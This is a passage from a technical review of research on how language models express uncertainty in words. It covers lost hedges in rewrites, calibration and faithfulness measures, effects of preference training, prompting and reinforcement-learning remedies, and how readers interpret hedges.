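Compression explains some of the increases in certainty. Hedges add words, and Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound too certain. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarizing Japanese YouTube transcripts mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. But several models raised certainty in 45% to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length.

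Belem and colleagues also found little evidence that models strengthen the claims they agree with. They asked each model how far it supported or opposed each scientific finding, and compared the answers with the direction and size of the change in certainty. The correlation was only about −0.1. This suggests that the views models state when asked have little effect on the changes, but what models have learned about a topic could still influence them in other ways.

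Models can drop hedges that they are able to recognize. When Du, Lu and Qu gave Gemini 2.5 Flash short passages and asked it to rate the certainty of a finding on five levels, it chose the right level 78% of the time. In its own summaries, it kept the right level for only 46% of the findings it mentioned. The rating task was easier because the prompt defined the levels and pointed to the finding. Even so, the model was weak at recognizing "possible" findings, with an F1 of 67, so it may lose some hedges because it misjudges them.

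Genre conventions could explain why rewriting text as news distorted certainty more than paraphrasing did. Science journalists often drop hedges, and a model may have learned in pretraining that news sounds confident. But genre can't fully explain the changes, because paraphrases changed certainty too, and the models distorted it more than the human news sentences did. Testing this explanation properly would require models trained on different amounts of science news, which nobody seems to have tried.

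Hedging conventions in scientific writing may be changing. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that the frequency of hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell 22.8% after language models came into wide use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while the frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. This drop is consistent with researchers using models to polish their abstracts, but the field's habits could have changed for other reasons. If models caused it, later models will learn from scientific text with fewer hedges.

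Post-training is the other main possible cause, since people who rate answers may prefer confident ones. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a research preview, generalized less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence that post-training is responsible, because a preview may have had as much preference training as a finished product. Belem and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results can't separate the effect of post-training from that of pretraining. Giving the same sentences to a pretrained model and its post-trained version would be a more direct test.

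## Whether a model's uncertainty words match its confidence

A tester can check the hedges in a model's rewrite of a report against the original. When a model answers a question from what it has learned, there is no original, so researchers compare its uncertainty words with either how often its answers are right (calibration) or the model's own confidence (faithful calibration). A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

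### Two kinds of calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives half of its answers with 60% confidence and the other half with 100%. If 60% of the first half and 80% of the second half are right, the error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1.

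Faithful calibration doesn't depend on which answers are right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score a response that makes n claims as

F = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

Here, dec is decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to claim Aᵢ based only on the response, and conf is the model's intrinsic confidence in the claim. The researchers estimate conf by having the model answer the same question 20 more times and calculating the share of those answers that don't contradict the claim. A perfect score is 1, and both missing and unnecessary hedges lower the score.

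Suppose a model's answers marked "probably" are right 60% of the time, although it gives the same answers in 90% of repeated samples. Suppose also that readers take "probably" to mean a 60% chance and "almost certainly" to mean a 90% chance.

| Wording | Gap from accuracy | Gap from the model's confidence | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0 | 30 points | 0.7 |
| "Almost certainly" | 30 points | 0 | 1.0 |

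The model's samples often agree on a wrong answer here, so no wording can match both its confidence and its accuracy. "Almost certainly" would accurately report the model's confidence, but "probably" is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the answer, because the model is overconfident.

To compare models, Yona and colleagues average F within ten bands of intrinsic confidence and then across the bands, so that each band counts equally. A model that never hedges scores 0.5. A model can score higher even if its hedges don't track its confidence. If it attached the same moderate hedge (dec = 0.5) to every answer, the average gap would be 0.25 and the score 0.75, although readers couldn't tell from its wording which answers it was more confident in.

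Yona and colleagues tested two GPT and three Gemini models on trivia questions. With a plain prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they didn't hedge at all, even when their sampled answers disagreed. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra, but the models' decisiveness still correlated only weakly with their confidence.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics and science questions. The models averaged 0.36 to 0.54 with a plain prompt and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of five simple prompts for each dataset.

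These scores depend on how accurately the judge model rates how decisive a sentence sounds. Liu, Yona and colleagues compared several judges with people's ratings of hedges in 300 short answers. The original scoring method from 2024 had a correlation of 0.21 with the ratings, and their own method had 0.67. The older scores are therefore a rough guide, although even an imprecise judge can detect that a model isn't hedging.

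### Whether each word has a stable meaning

The faithfulness score assumes that a model uses "perhaps" for the same level of confidence as a reader would. A model might instead use "perhaps" whenever it is 90% confident. This would mislead most readers, but someone who knew the pattern could still infer the model's confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models use each uncertainty word at a consistent level of confidence.

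They give each marker a meaning specific to the model. The "marker internal confidence" of marker E is the model's average confidence in the S sentences where it uses E:

MIC(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(s)

They calculate this separately for each model and dataset. In the invented example, the value for "probably" is 0.9, regardless of how readers interpret the word.

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five sizes of Qwen3, on 11 datasets. They prompted the models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain. They then used another model to extract the markers, and ignored any that appeared fewer than ten times. They also counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, which turned out to be very important.

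They then calculated seven measures. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Measure | What it compares | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Error within a task | A marker's average confidence on a dataset's training questions, and the model's confidence when using it on the test questions | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Error across tasks | The same, with test questions from a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
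| Variation across tasks | One marker's average confidence in different datasets (coefficient of variation) | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Variation between markers | Different markers' average confidence in one dataset (coefficient of variation) | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Rank correlation | The order of the markers in two datasets | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation with accuracy | A marker's average confidence and the model's accuracy, across datasets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
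| Correlation with faithfulness | A marker's average confidence and the model's faithfulness score, across datasets | −0.66 to 0.68 |

Confidence levels carried over poorly from one task to another. Every model's error was larger across tasks than within a task, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who had learned what GPT-5's markers mean on one dataset would misjudge its confidence on another by about 26 percentage points on average.

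The order of the markers seemed to carry over much better. Eleven of the 13 models had a rank correlation of at least 0.68, so a marker that went with high confidence on one dataset usually did on another too. But much of this consistency came from unhedged sentences. The table shows five models' rank correlations with and without those sentences.

| Model | Unhedged sentences included | Unhedged sentences excluded |
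|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Most of these models reliably distinguish hedging from not hedging, but they are much less consistent about whether "likely" expresses more confidence than "perhaps". Qwen3 1.7B is an odd exception, especially since the much larger Qwen3 32B has one of the biggest drops in consistency.

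A marker's meaning can stay stable across tasks simply because the model uses nearly every marker at about the same confidence. In that case, a reader learns very little from which marker the model chose. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error both within and across tasks, but it also tied for the least variation between markers (0.08) and had the lowest rank correlation (0.32).

Liu and Cohan argue that a narrow range of confidence doesn't explain the small differences between markers, because the models' confidence generally ran from 0 to 1 within a task. But confidence can cover the whole range even when most answers are near the top. A capable model is sure of most of its answers, which would bring the average confidence for each marker closer together. It would help to know how far apart these averages are on questions where the model's confidence is spread evenly.

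Several models used the same marker at lower confidence on datasets where they were less accurate. "Probably" may therefore indicate less confidence in an answer on a hard subject than in one on an easy subject. A reader can't correct for this without knowing how accurate the model is on the subject.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) had run a similar study, *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, with a different definition of "marker confidence". They defined it as the share of answers with a given marker that are right, so "probably" in the invented example would have a value of 0.6 instead of 0.9. They tested seven models on seven datasets. The table compares the markers' average calibration error with that of the percentages the models gave when asked.

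| | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Markers, same dataset | 8.2% |
| Markers, different dataset | 17.7% |
| Stated percentages | 16.6% |

A model's words were therefore a better guide than its numbers for someone who had already checked the words on similar questions, but they were no better on a new kind of question.

The average rank correlation was only 0.21, much lower than most of Liu and Cohan's. The models, datasets and definitions all differ, but a good part of the gap is probably due to this study leaving out unhedged answers, since it counted only those with an explicit marker. Without unhedged sentences, four of the five models in the rank-correlation table also fall below 0.5.

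The 2025 study overstates one criticism. It treats the near absence of markers with an accuracy below 10% as a significant failure to express uncertainty, but two of its datasets consist of yes-or-no questions, where a model that knows nothing is still right about half the time. On those questions, "I'm only guessing" would have a marker confidence of about 50% even if the model really was guessing.

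### How post-training changes hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. With a plain prompt, 5% of the answers contained an epistemic marker. When prompts encouraged markers or step-by-step reasoning, 20% of the answers had boosters, such as "I'm certain", and 14% had hedges. The models were right in 53% of the answers with boosters and 32% of those with hedges, where guessing would give 25%. The markers therefore gave some information about accuracy, but nearly half of the answers with boosters were wrong.

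To find the cause, the researchers compared three GPT-3 models at different stages of training. The pretrained and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than boosters, while the model trained on human preferences used more boosters. The pretrained Llama 2 models also used more hedges, while their chat versions, which had both instruction tuning and preference training, mostly used more boosters. The Llama comparison can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training, and the GPT-3 models may have differed in other ways, but both comparisons are consistent with preference training as the cause.

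Preference training usually relies on a reward model, which learns from people's choices how to score responses. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues used a public reward model to score responses, worded in 30 different ways, to questions about capital cities.

| Wording | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Booster | 0.82 |
| Hedge | −1.86 |

A model trained to maximize this reward would learn to avoid hedges and also to prefer "It's Nouakchott" to "I'm certain it's Nouakchott". This fits the finding that models mostly answer without any marker.

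The human choices used to train the reward model showed a weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected responses. People may have rejected some hedged responses for other reasons, such as a less complete answer, so the small gap is weak evidence that they dislike hedges themselves. The reward model's scores are better evidence of what preference training rewards, because the questions stayed the same while the wording changed.

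*MetaFaith* provides newer evidence on the stages of training. It tested three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers first fine-tuned the model on example answers, then trained it on preferences, and finally used reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check. The last column gives the correlation between how decisive the model sounded and how confident it was, calculated from dataset averages.

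| Stage | Faithfulness, plain prompt | Faithfulness, best prompt | Decisiveness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| After example answers | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| After preference training | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| After checkable rewards | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Liu, Yona and colleagues emphasize the third column and suggest that reinforcement learning may help a model follow instructions to express uncertainty. But the improvement is tiny, and the correlations are less favourable. The pretrained model sounded less sure on datasets where it was less confident, and this link disappeared after preference training. Meta's post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B also had a correlation near zero (−0.09). The pretrained Qwen2.5 7B started at only 0.14, so the pattern isn't universal. The averages also can't show whether, within a dataset, a model hedged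 the answers it was less confident in.

Post-trained models do use the language of doubt in some contexts. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 75 argumentative essays by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It separates markers tied to evidence or possibility, such as "may", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but gives no grounds for doubt, such as vague remarks about how complex a question is.

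| Markers per sentence | Experts | Other people | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed hesitancy | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |

The models used twice as much performed hesitancy as either group of people, and about as many genuine markers as you would expect from a competent writer. They also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 3% for the experts.

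The prompt may have caused some of this, because it told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi argues that this instruction probably reduced hesitancy put on for show, but a model could just as easily respond to it by adding phrases that sound humble. A language model labelled the markers, without a formal check against human coders. The labels depend only on wording, so nobody measured whether the models were unsure of the claims they hedged.

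### Attempts to improve the match

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. *MetaFaith* is a method of writing system prompts that tell a model to pay attention to its own confidence. The most successful version describes the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning a good sense of when it is likely to be right, and adds examples of hedges. Liu, Yona and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write many such prompts. They report that faithfulness improved by up to 61%, and 83% of the time people preferred the resulting answers to those from a prompt that simply asked for hedging.

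The table shows how much of the benefit came from each part of the prompt. The scores are for a set of trivia questions, with prompts that GPT-4o wrote.

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Advice on hedges only | Advice and metacognitive framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

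For three of the four models, most of the improvement came from the advice on hedges, without mentioning metacognition. No score is above 0.75, which a model could get by hedging everything to the same moderate degree, so the scores don't establish that the models learned to hedge in the right places.

When Liu and Cohan gave four models a metacognitive prompt, the differences in confidence between markers shrank in every case. For Llama 3.1 8B, the coefficient of variation fell from 0.29 to 0.13. The prompt may have made the models sound more suitably cautious overall but made their choice between "likely" and "perhaps" less informative.

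Liu, Yona and colleagues tried three methods for improving ordinary calibration. Two of them seemed to make faithfulness much worse, with scores falling to between 0.10 and 0.29. The researchers interpret this as a conflict between the two kinds of calibration, but part of the drop may come from the measure. If a model's answers cover every level of confidence, even the worst possible hedging scores 0.25, so lower scores suggest that some levels were missing. A later paper from the same group replaced the measure partly because it is sensitive to how a model's confidence is distributed.

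*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the prompt. It trains a model to put a numerical confidence score after each sentence. A second model then replaces each score with a suitable hedge.

During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question. The reward for an answer depends mainly on how well its scores match the agreement among samples, but also on correctness, ordinary calibration and format. The model is then asked to predict how faithful its scores were. If the prediction is P and the true share of faithful scores is G, the accuracy of this self-assessment is

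Z = 1 − (P − G)²

In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, an answer influences the model more the further its reward is above the group's average. Here, if an answer's faithfulness is above average, the training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Among above-average answers, the model therefore learns most from those whose quality it judged correctly.

The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets. The table gives the average faithfulness on their revised measure, with accuracy in parentheses.

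| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 (31%) | 0.54 (55%) |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 (28%) | 0.63 (51%) |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, numbers | 0.77 (40%) | 0.51 (59%) |
| Metacognitive feedback, numbers | 0.84 (41%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Metacognitive feedback, edited into words | 0.82 (41%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Even with *MetaFaith* prompts, GPT-5 scored only 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The trained models also improved on ordinary calibration, so the two kinds of calibration don't have to conflict. The paper's headline gain of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning is for Qwen3, and the gain for Llama was 9%.

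The table also shows that the *MetaFaith* prompt lowered both models' accuracy by three or four points, although the 2025 paper described accuracy as largely preserved. A smaller problem is that the original Llama scores are identical on all ten datasets to those the 2025 paper reported with the older measure, so the comparison with the original model may mix two measures.

Much of the success comes from the combined system, in which the trained model supplies a number and the editing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, chooses the words from a list that matches numbers to hedges. Using the same list for every task avoids the problem of unstable markers, but the result doesn't show that the trained model itself learned to use "probably" consistently. The editing model could also have distorted certainty, as models often do when they rewrite text, but the small difference between the last two rows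 suggests that it added little distortion. Another option is to steer a model along its internal direction for verbal uncertainty, as Ji and colleagues did, but this requires access to the model's activations.

### How readers interpret the words

Even if a model's "probably" matches its confidence, readers may misinterpret it. Steyvers and colleagues showed people a question and a model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They chose difficult questions so that few people could rely on their own knowledge.

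With the models' usual explanations, people trusted the models too much on the multiple-choice questions and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | The model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
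| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but it didn't reach the reader.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge may therefore have less effect at the start of a long, fluent explanation than on its own.

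Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers didn't become more accurate, though, probably because they lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when they distrusted the model's.

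Readers also draw conclusions from missing markers, so a model that never hedges sounds sure of everything, even if it never claims to be. In an experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 25 people saw only how an AI agent's answer began, then decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on about 90% of the answers with boosters and a similar share of the plain statements, but looked up about 90% of the hedged ones.

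Other groups played 50 rounds of this game and learned after each round whether the agent had been right. When the agent used boosters for right answers and hedges for wrong ones, people made the correct choice 97% of the time. A third group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the later rounds, when the agent's markers were accurate again, their choices were 86% correct. People who had instead seen five hedged right answers recovered fully, to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the difference suggests that confident wrong answers harm people's later choices more than hedged right answers do.

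### Calibration and the status of training claims

None of these measures uses the model's training text, and a model's samples can agree to the same degree for very different reasons. The examples in this table are invented, except for Hogwarts.

| Training text | The model's samples | Faithful answer | Was the claim's status retained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of articles say that a drug "may" reduce migraines | All say that it does | "It reduces migraines." | No |
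| Articles flatly state different founding years for a festival | Six in ten say 1962 | "Probably 1962." | There was no hedge to retain |
| Nothing about a village's population | Every sample gives a different figure | "I'm only guessing." | There was no claim to retain |
| Novels describe Hogwarts as a school in Scotland | All say Scotland | "It's in Scotland." | Not in this answer, which omits that the school is fictional |

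Each of these answers could get a perfect faithfulness score. The first would also be correct if the drug works, and a model that gave many such answers could be well calibrated in the ordinary sense, even though it had replaced the source's "may" with a statement of fact.

Training with metacognitive feedback greatly improved faithfulness without comparing answers with the wording of pretraining articles. It could therefore teach a model to report its confidence accurately even if the model had retained none of the hedges in those articles.

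Poor calibration also doesn't prove that a model has lost a claim's epistemic status. A model may correctly report, when asked, that the evidence for a drug came from one small trial, yet still answer "Yes, it works" because preference training discouraged hedging. Testing whether the status was lost or just left out of the answer would require comparing a model trained on hedged documents with one trained on flat statements of the same claim, and asking both about the evidence as well as the claim. Slocum and colleagues' experiments don't include this comparison.
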